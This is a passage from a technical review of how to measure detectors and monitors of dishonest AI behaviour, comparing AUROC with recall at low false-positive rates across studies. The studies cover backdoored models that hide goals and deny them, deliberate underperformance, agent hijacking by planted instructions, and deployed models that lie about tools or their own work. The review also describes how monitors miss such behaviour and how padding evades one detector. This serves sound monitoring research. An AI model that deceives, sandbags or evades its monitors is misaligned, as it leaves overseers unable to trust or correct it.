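| Kimi K3 | The agent's own model | 0.978 | 70% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 61% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.957 | 54% | 0% |

For each of the three agents, the detector with the highest AUROC also has the highest recall, and the probe's recall is close to the estimate or above it. But three detectors with AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.980 have recalls of 35%, 73% and 76%. On the Qwen agent, Haiku has a higher AUROC than the agent's own model but a lower recall.

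Most of the text monitors fall short of the estimate, and tied scores explain the worst cases. GPT-6.1 Sol gave many negative steps the maximum score of 100, and the researchers also counted requests blocked by its provider as maximum suspicion. Together these made up 4.6% to 11.9% of the negative steps, so any threshold that flagged steps gave an FPR above 1%.

A recall of zero can mislead too. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored itself, 1.03% of the negative steps scored 100, so flagging the steps with that score would have slightly exceeded the 1% limit on false positives. A limit of 1.1% would have allowed it to flag them all.

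Precision would barely have separated the detectors on this test set, because nearly half the steps are positive. On the Qwen agent's steps, precision at a 1% false positive rate is about 98% for the probe and 97% for Haiku. If only one step in a thousand were positive, precision would be about 7% for the probe and 3% for Haiku.

#### Results on SHADE-Arena

On SHADE-Arena, AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR agree for some agents but not for others. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the two simpler probes have AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.94 and recalls of 16% and 31%, while the two more complex probes both have AUROCs of 0.98 and recalls of 61% and 65%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the four probes' AUROCs are within 0.05 of each other, but their recalls range from 29% to 46%.

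As with the hallucination detector Lynx-8B, the choice of FPR limit can reverse a ranking. These are the results for two detectors on Nemotron-3 Ultra, where the linear probe had the highest recall of the four at a 1% FPR:

| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 46% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 17% | 89% |

Haiku scored zero because the steps that it refused to score, or that its provider blocked, again counted as maximum suspicion. A team that ignored refusals, or sent them to a second monitor, might get a very different result from the same model.

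Hollinsworth and colleagues set every threshold on the same negative steps they used to measure the FPR. With many thousands of negatives, this hardly distorts the comparison, but it doesn't test whether a threshold would give the same FPR on new work. On BashArena, they asked specifically about a "hidden side task" because the general question produced too many false positives in long runs. People using a monitor in practice would not know so precisely what to ask about.

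### Denials of hidden goals

The same team tested whether probes can tell a lie from an honest statement when the words are the same. They used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detectors. The positives were denials of the model's own goal, and the negatives were denials of goals it did not have.

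The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

FAR.AI built the eighth model. If its instructions say the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. If they say the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model.

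| Bird Labs model | AUROC | Recall at 2% FPR | Equal-spread estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | 0.997 | 94% | 97% |
| Free tier | 0.75 | 2% | 14% |

For enterprise customers, the AUROC of 0.997 guarantees a recall of at least 85% at a 2% FPR. On the free tier, recall is no better than chance, even though the AUROC is well above it.

The probe's recall of 2% on the free tier may be due to wrong labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, its denial is not a lie, and the probe is right not to flag it. Neither measure can be used to check this, since both are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct.

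### Groups that report the AUROC

Other groups published fewer figures, usually because they were asking a different question. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) studied whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie can recognize others. They first asked a language model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. They did this in 12 settings, including playing chess badly on purpose and agreeing with a user's mistake. A judge model reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them, so some of the scores below may reflect labeling errors.

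The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truths. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but AUROC on new types reached only between 0.70 and 0.75. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no extra training.

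Hopkins and colleagues chose the AUROC over accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold, which may be unsuitable if the detector's probabilities are poorly calibrated. This is a good reason to avoid accuracy at a default threshold, but recall at a fixed FPR avoids the problem just as well because, like the AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores.

The fall from 0.95 to about 0.75 is strong evidence that the detectors rank unfamiliar lies much less well, but it is little help in judging whether they could still be useful. Since recall never falls as the FPR rises, a detector with recall r at an FPR of f has an AUROC of at least r·(1 − f), so its recall can't exceed AUROC / (1 − f). At a 1% FPR, an AUROC of 0.75 is compatible with any recall from 0 to 76%. A detector that scored half of the new lies above every honest statement and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.75,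 and could be worth running as a monitor. A detector that gave all the new lies slightly raised scores could have the same AUROC, but would not be worth running.

#### Whether the information is there at all

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give a different reason for using the AUROC. They wanted to know where in a language model the signs of a lie appear, and whether a simple probe can separate lies from honest answers there. They argue that a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is best for that purpose. They acknowledge that a detector in real use would need a strict limit on its FPR, which they leave to future work.

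Their results show why recall is hard to interpret without an FPR. Besides the AUROC, they report recall at a default threshold of 0.5. These are some of their results for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with probes that read activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column, which is not in the study, follows from the bound above. That bound also means that the FPR must be at least 1 − AUROC / recall.

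| Probe and test | AUROC | Recall at default threshold | Lowest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, lies about being human or an AI | 0.84 | 99% | 15% |
| Follow-up question, same lies | 0.55 | 81% | 32% |
| Logistic probe, wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 76% | 59% |
| Logistic probe, denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |

The probe with 99% recall must also have flagged at least 15% of the honest answers. The probe in the third row has 76% recall but an AUROC far below chance, and it flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

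In the last row, the probe ranks honest answers above lies most of the time. A probe trained on half of that test's own data reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the other half, so the activations do contain the relevant information. AUROC is suited to the question Moustafa and colleagues asked, but it doesn't measure how many lies any of these probes would catch at an FPR low enough for monitoring.

#### Pooled scores

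Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked language models how likely their own answers were to be true and treated a low estimate as a sign of deception. The AUROC was up to 0.99 when they pooled answers from all their prompts, some of which told the model to give a false answer. When they compared only answers to the same kind of prompt, and no prompt asked for a false answer, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.88 for two models on two benchmarks.

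The pooled figure is less useful for a monitor. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect differences between the prompts. Mixing instructed lies with ordinary honest answers creates many pairs that are easy to rank, which raises the AUROC. The models also chose from only ten levels of belief, so tied scores could make a 1% FPR unattainable, as they did for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Balanced accuracy

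Cooney and colleagues, whose hidden-goal models appear above, chose a third measure, balanced accuracy. This is the average of the recall and the share of honest outputs that the detector leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

They chose balanced accuracy because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight, so the result doesn't depend on how many of each a test contains. Random flagging scores 0.5 at any threshold.

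The study compares four detectors. The Apollo probe reads activations while the model gives its answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a judge model that reads the transcript and the reasoning.

For the first three, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary responses from Alpaca, a general dataset. They then tested the detectors on lies the model was prompted to tell and on lies from 13 models they had trained to hide something. The figures are medians.

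| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to check that the models were lying. This favored any detector that reads the reasoning.

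The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so a team that looked only at the AUROC would have no reason to prefer either. Their balanced accuracies, however, are 0.52 and 0.65. Recall minus the FPR equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so recall exceeds the FPR by 4 percentage points for the Apollo probe and by 30 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

The Apollo probe may have learned something about trained lies despite its balanced accuracy of 0.52, because any detector with low recall at a strict threshold scores close to 0.5 on that measure. If the probe's FPR stayed at 1%, its recall would be 5%, not far below the 9% that the equal-spread estimate gives for an AUROC of 0.75.

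The main weakness of balanced accuracy for rare events is that it treats a percentage point of FPR as equal to a percentage point of recall. A score of 0.65 could describe either of these detectors, shown here with 100 lies among 100,000 outputs:

| Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1% | 0.65 | 31 | 999 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.65 | 65 | 34,965 |

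The 1% calibration doesn't show which description is closer, because honest answers to probing questions about hidden goals may score higher than ordinary Alpaca responses. The study also charts recall for the trained models, so a reader can calculate the FPR as recall + 1 − 2 × balanced accuracy. But the charts don't show recall at the same FPR for every detector.

Cooney and colleagues also found that recall at a fixed FPR can depend heavily on how the threshold is set. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed the Apollo probe, reported that it detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% FPR. Their code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the honest responses, but the probe scored each response by averaging its token scores. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using those averages, recall on a roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC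 would not have revealed the error, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Which results can inform deployment

To estimate how many true and false alarms a detector will raise, a team needs its recall and FPR at the same threshold, measured on the same kind of unit. Only some of the studies report both rates this way.

| Study | Main measure | Recall at a low FPR | What is missing for a deployment estimate |
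|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | AUROC and recall | Yes, per step | Results at a threshold set on separate data |
| Zhang and colleagues | AUROC and recall | Yes, but with the FPR per turn | The share of honest runs flagged |
| Cooney and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | Only with a threshold set on other text | Recall at a common FPR on the test's honest answers |
| Hopkins and colleagues | AUROC | No | Recall and FPR at any threshold |
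| Moustafa and colleagues | AUROC | No | The FPR that goes with the reported recall |
| Asad and colleagues | AUROC | Not in the main results | Recall and FPR within one kind of prompt |

The studies that report only an AUROC still support conclusions about ranking, such as that detectors do much worse on unfamiliar lies. They can't show that a detector is ready for use as a monitor, or that one with a middling AUROC is useless. On BashArena, the five detectors with AUROCs above 0.97 had recalls between 35% and 92% at a 1% FPR. Anyone with access to a detector's scores could calculate its recall at that FPR from the same scores used for its AUROC.

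## Which prevalence and which honest outputs the test should use

At a 1% FPR, the precision of the best BashArena probe would fall from about 98% to 7% if one step in a thousand were positive instead of nearly half. Researchers include many dishonest outputs in their tests because they need enough of them to measure recall. Precision is easy to recompute for a more realistic prevalence, but the result can still be far off if the honest outputs in the test differ from those in actual use.

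### Recomputing precision

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula for the precision a classifier would have at a chosen reference prevalence, π₀. If the test set has prevalence π, then:

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

The weight w is the number of honest outputs that each honest output in the test set represents. Suppose a test set has 500 dishonest and 500 honest outputs, and the classifier flags 360 of the dishonest ones and 5 of the honest ones. Its precision is 360 / 365, or 99%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, w is 999, so the 5 false alarms count as 4,995 and precision falls to 360 / 5,355, or 7%. The precision formula from the first section gives the same result with a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 1%.

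Siblini and colleagues calculate calibrated average precision by giving false alarms the same weight at every threshold, then averaging the precisions as usual. "Calibrated" here means adjusted to a reference prevalence and doesn't refer to setting a threshold. Richardson and colleagues found that no simple rescaling of the final AUPRC removes the effect of prevalence, but this correction works because it changes the weight of each false alarm before the averaging.

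In the ten-output example, w is 666 for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. The precisions at the four dishonest outputs become 1, 1, 0.0045 and 0.0015, and average precision falls from 0.81 to 0.50. Even 0.50 is far too high, because the top two dishonest outputs keep a precision of 1 only because none of the six honest outputs scored higher, and six are too few to show how many in a thousand would score higher.

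The F₁ score needs the same correction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper about a tool for interpreting language models, writes it as:

F₁ at π₀ = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + FNR + FPR·(1 − π₀)/π₀)

where FNR is the share of positives that the classifier misses. The classifier with 72% recall at a 1% FPR has an F₁ of 0.83 on a balanced test and 0.12 at 1 in 1,000.

An older way to change the prevalence is to discard cases at random until the test set has the desired mix. Siblini and colleagues compared this with their formula on card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. Averaged over 1,000 random draws, discarding gave almost the same results as the formula, but the result from any single draw could be too high or too low, depending on which cases were removed.

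These corrections all assume that only prevalence changes between the test and actual use. Dishonest outputs must get the same distribution of scores in use as in the test, and so must honest outputs.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines how both prevalence and the choice of negatives affect a detector's precision. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's tool calls. Like honesty classifiers, they have to find a few bad runs among many good ones.

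The researchers first audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported an ROC or precision-recall curve or the area under one. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs. The test pool had 831 hijacked runs and 825 negatives (600 ordinary and 225 hard). For each detector in the table, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data and calculated precision assuming a 2% attack rate.

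| Detector | AUROC | Calibrated average precision at 2% | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behavior | 0.879 | 0.232 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.382 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor | 0.856 | 0.089 | 77% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 0.984 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% |

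The logistic regression would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one, although about 80% of its alarms on the test pool are true. Some of the low precision comes from the threshold, since a detector with this AUROC can reach 80% recall only by flagging many harmless runs. A stricter threshold would catch fewer attacks but raise fewer false alarms per attack caught, which is why the calibrated average precision is three times the precision in the last column.

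AlignmentCheck and the logistic regression show how much precision at a single threshold and average precision can differ. At these thresholds their precision is about the same, but the logistic regression's average precision is more than twice as high because it ranks the most suspicious runs better. That advantage would not help a team that needed to catch three-quarters of attacks.

In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded hijacked runs until they made up only 2% of all runs. That left about 17 hijacked runs alongside the 825 negatives, whereas reweighting keeps all 831. The confidence interval for the logistic regression's average precision was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting.

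### Easy and hard negatives

The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Its precision at a 2% attack rate therefore depends heavily on which negatives the test includes:

| Negatives in the test | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test pool | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

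This threefold range occurs with the same detector, threshold and prevalence. The overall FPR is an average of the rates for each kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is:

FPR = h·FPR(hard) + (1 − h)·FPR(ordinary)

where h is the share of honest outputs that are hard negatives. A team that reports the two rates separately lets readers insert their own h, just as they can insert their own prevalence.

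The mix matters even more at the strict thresholds a monitor would need. Suppose an honesty classifier catches 43% of dishonest outputs, flags 0.05% of ordinary honest outputs, and flags 5% of hard negatives, such as truthful denials of a hidden goal. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be:

| Hard negatives among honest outputs | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 46% |
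| 1% | 0.10% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 7% |
| 50% | 2.53% | 1.7% |

When 1% of honest outputs are hard negatives, they cause half of the false alarms. A test made only of everyday chat would miss them and overstate precision, while a test made half of hard negatives would understate it enough to make a good monitor look useless. Hard negatives are useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses, as long as the team weights them by how often they occur in use.

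Some cases don't clearly belong to either class. AgentDrift and AgentDojo, a second benchmark of recorded agent runs, both include attacks that failed. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the logistic regression on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.473. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the negatives raised the AUROC to 0.626 with no change to the detector. An honesty classifier might raise a similar question about how to label an output in which the model considered lying and then told the truth.

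#### Wrong labels and giveaway words

Mislabeled negatives can also ruin a precision estimate. If 1% of the outputs labeled honest were really dishonest, a perfect classifier would flag them and appear to have an FPR of 1%. Its estimated precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would then be 9%, even though all its alarms were correct.

The word-frequency classifier has the opposite problem. It flagged no negatives on AgentDrift, mostly because the program that wrote the runs used different templates for ordinary and hijacked ones. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.52. A team that writes its honest and dishonest outputs in different ways could easily make the same mistake.

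### Why prevalence does not reorder detectors

An alarm multiplies the odds that an output is dishonest by TPR / FPR. The starting odds are the same for every detector run on the same outputs, so they cancel when we compare two detectors. The detector with the higher TPR / FPR at its threshold has the higher precision at any prevalence.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) illustrates this with tools that check reference lists for citations that a language model made up. On the main test set of 1,119 references, 54% of them false, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false references and flagged 41.1% of the real ones. Its precision was about 71%. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flagged references would be real. The table shows five of the tools, with precision calculated from their recall and FPR.

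| Checker | Recall | FPR | TPR / FPR | Precision at 50% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 90% | 16.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 85% | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| Lookup of the paper's identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 84% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 67% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 56% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

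The ranking is the same in all three precision columns. The simple lookup has the lowest FPR but only the third-highest precision, because it catches so few false references. For half of the alarms to be true, TPR / FPR would have to be 49 at a 2% base rate and 999 at 0.1%, far above any ratio in the table.

Kim and colleagues call a prevalence of 2% realistic for a conference but acknowledge the evidence for it is loose. The audit they cite found false references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers, which is 1.1% of papers and a much smaller share of references. If each of the 53 papers had two false references and every paper listed 50 references, about 0.04% of references would be false, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be 0.4%. Submissions that had not yet passed peer review might contain more false references, and the audit may have missed some.

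#### Averages can change the order

The rule applies to precision at a fixed threshold. Average precision combines many thresholds, and the weight it gives each one depends on prevalence. Suppose one detector scores 30% of dishonest outputs above every honest output and the rest at random, while another spreads all the dishonest outputs evenly among the highest-scoring fifth of the honest ones. On a balanced test, the first has an average precision of 0.73 and the second 0.83. When 1 in 1,000 outputs is dishonest, the figures are 0.30 and 0.005.

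Siblini and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They ranked 30 models on each of four datasets with fewer than 1% positives. When they adjusted the precision-based scores to a reference prevalence (π₀) of 50%, the resulting rankings were closer to the AUROC rankings than to the rankings from the unadjusted scores. They advise setting π₀ close to the real prevalence when choosing a model, and setting it to the lowest prevalence a team expects when estimating the worst case in deployment.

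The F₁ score can also reverse an order, as a study of covert manipulation shows.

### Judges of hidden intentions

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models can recognize manipulation in other models' answers. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including undisclosed advertising, emotional pressure and deliberate vagueness, and had two small models write 4,000 answers, half of them manipulative. Ten language models judged the answers, sometimes with a description of the kind of manipulation to look for and sometimes without.

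The table gives average rates for some of these judges and for the newer GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately. The precision figures are calculated from those rates, which the study reports to the nearest percentage point.

| Judge | Recall | FPR | Precision at 50% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told what to look for | 88% | 10% | 90% | 49% | 8% |
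| GPT-4.1, not told | 80% | 19% | 81% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, not told | 73% | 10% | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| o3, not told | 48% | 3% | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4, not told | 98% | 66% | 60% | 14% | 1% |

Even with a description of the manipulation, GPT-4.1 would raise about 11 false alarms for each true one at a prevalence of 1%. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that false alarms will overwhelm auditors unless false positive rates are extremely low. The ratio is calculated from a balanced test, so it doesn't show what rare manipulation looks like in practice. They also point out that some false positives may be correct, because an answer can contain a different kind of manipulation from the one in its label.

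Their claim that stronger judges don't help is less convincing. It relies partly on GPT-5.4's F₁, which was slightly lower than GPT-4.1's on the balanced test (0.75 against 0.77). At a prevalence of 1%, GPT-5.4's F₁ would be 0.13 and GPT-4.1's would be 0.08. The change is larger for o3, which had the lowest F₁ of the ten original judges when they didn't know what to look for. At 1%, its F₁ would be 0.22, well above GPT-4.1's. o3 misses half of the manipulative answers, which lowers its F₁ a lot on a balanced test, but its low FPR matters more when manipulation is rare.

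### When the honest outputs change

Recomputing precision for a new prevalence doesn't help if the honest outputs in use score differently from those in the test. For example, Kim and colleagues found that many language models flagged references to real papers published after their training data ended, apparently because the models didn't recognize the papers. GPT-5.1's FPR was 41% for papers from 2021–2023 and 76% for papers from 2024–2025.

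Changing the honest outputs can change which detector is more precise, although changing the prevalence can't. In tests from May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 16% on the older papers at a 2% base rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 11%. On the newer papers, Gemini's FPR rose from 5% to 25% while Sonnet's stayed at about 12%, so their precisions at the same base rate would be 5% and 12%.

Abbasi and colleagues saw a similar failure when they hid the agent's tool names to imitate a deployment with unfamiliar tools. At the same threshold, the sequence model's FPR rose from 4.5% to 74%. AlignmentCheck, which they did not train on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, ranked runs well on both benchmarks, but its precision still depended on the benchmark. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its own yes-or-no rule, it flagged 3.8% of the negatives on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its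 precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

Dishonest outputs can change too. An attacker could cut the logistic regression's recall from 77% to 3% by adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text, because the regression scores short tool results as more suspicious.

#### Thresholds set on curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a jailbreak detector's threshold keeps the same FPR when harmless prompts come from real users instead of researchers. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each detector, they set a threshold that flagged 5% of the prompts in a sample from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users of a chatbot.

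The table shows the results for MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. The last column uses a threshold set on other ToxicChat prompts.

| Language model | FPR on real prompts, threshold from curated prompts | FPR on real prompts, threshold from real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% |

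A reviewer who expected 5,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless prompts would have received between 11,600 and 27,200. The curated sample's small size (200 prompts) doesn't explain the gap, since ToxicChat samples of the same size gave lower FPRs. The gap arises partly because MTK and another detector, a linear probe, also use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and so give them lower scores than real users' prompts. But a detector that uses no example prompts, and only measures how unusual the text is, also had an FPR above 5% with all four language models. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the curated thresholds gave FPRs above the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

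Setting the threshold on real prompts corrected the FPR but lowered recall. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had depended on an FPR almost five times the stated one.

The thresholds that Cooney and colleagues set on Alpaca, another general set of instructions, could fail in the same way.

### How often deployed models are dishonest

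A realistic prevalence has to be measured in real use, and few companies publish one. The most detailed figures are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including several forms of dishonesty. The conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, with identifying information removed. The sample excluded business accounts, the programming tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

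The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The precision columns assume the running example's recall of 72% at a 1% FPR and 43% at a 0.1% FPR.

| Behavior | Rate per 100,000 turns | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 19% | 58% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 13% | 47% |
| Pretending a calculation was a web search | 35.2 | 2% | 13% |
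| Claiming to be working in the background | 8.3 | 0.6% | 3% |

Williams and colleagues also found 259.1 cases of misrepresenting completed work and 246.8 of concealing uncertainty per 100,000 turns. Together, all the categories that involve some form of dishonesty cover about 1.1% of turns, or less if some turns fall into several categories. The fabricated facts category may also include honest mistakes. The running example's prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is well within the range in the table but far below the 16% to 86% in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

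These figures are the shares of turns that a grader flagged, so they depend on the grader's own errors. If we knew its recall and FPR, we could correct for them:

prevalence = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of fabricated facts. A flagged share of 0.322% then means a true rate of 0.40% if the grader's false positive rate (FPR) is zero, 0.28% if the FPR is 0.1%, and only 0.03% if the FPR is 0.3%. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier reports, but acknowledge the graders may be imperfect.

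The rates do limit how many false alarms the graders can have raised. The grader for claims of background work flagged 8.3 turns per 100,000, so its FPR on this traffic can't be much above 0.008%. This is hundreds of times lower than the FPR of any judge in *Unknown Unknowns*, but the comparison favors the grader because background work never comes up in most ordinary conversations, so nearly all of its negatives are easy.

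Rates for other uses are harder to find. The newsletter article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that deception and concealed uncertainty each affected less than 1% of traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents. This is only an upper limit, and precision can vary enormously across rates below 1%.

#### Estimating the rate before release

A company can't observe a new model's dishonesty in use before releasing it. To estimate it beforehand, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, the safety report published with the model, describes a pilot of this approach. The estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. For lying about tools, the estimate was 198.2 per 100,000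 turns and the actual rate was 206.8. The largest error was for calculations disguised as web searches, where the estimate was 1.7 and the actual rate was 35.2.

Researchers outside the company can do something similar with public conversations. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The replies could also serve as realistic honest outputs for setting a classifier's threshold, since they answer real users' questions.

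Prevalence can also change from one model to the next. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. At a 0.1% FPR, the running example's precision for that behavior would have risen from 22% to 47%, even if the classifier had not improved.

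## How much data a low false-positive rate takes to measure

Many honesty tests contain only a few hundred honest outputs, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%, so a critic of low-FPR measures can object that reviewers are asking for figures researchers can't measure. The strength of the objection depends on the number of honest outputs, the number of lies and the quality of the labels.

### No false alarms in a small test

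Suppose a classifier flags none of the n honest outputs in a test. If its true FPR is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest FPR still plausible. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this FPR is roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 300 honest outputs, we can rule out a false-positive rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. A rate of 0.9% would produce about 900 false alarms on 100,000 honest outputs.

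### Certifying a threshold

To meet an FPR limit, a team normally picks a threshold using a calibration set, a group of honest outputs kept apart from the test set. The obvious method for a 5% limit is to choose the threshold that flags 5% of the calibration set. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets. About half of the resulting thresholds had a true FPR above 5%.

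A team that wants more confidence than a coin flip needs a stricter threshold, and the strictest one its data can supply is the highest honest score. The true FPR at that score exceeds a limit α only if all m calibration outputs happened to miss the top fraction α of honest scores, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the minimum numbers are:

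| FPR limit | Independent honest units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A team with only the minimum amount of data has to use the highest honest score as its threshold, which is usually much stricter than necessary. With more data, it can use a lower score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets the threshold at the r-th highest of m honest scores and uses the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution as an upper bound on the true FPR. The team picks the largest r whose bound is within the limit.

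The table applies this rule to the running example, the classifier with an AUROC of 0.98, for an FPR limit of 0.1%.

| Honest outputs for calibration | Threshold | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest honest score | 0.033% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 41% |

At an FPR of exactly 0.1%, the classifier would catch 43% of lies. Certifying that limit with the minimum amount of data would make it miss more than a quarter of those lies.

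These sample sizes are easy to reach for single responses, since honest outputs are plentiful. They are harder to reach for long agent sessions, since each session may take hours to run and counts as only one example.

Hard FPR limits are also awkward during development. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the researchers tried a metric with hard FPR cut-offs but found it too confusing because of sudden jumps in the result.

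### How many lies a recall figure needs

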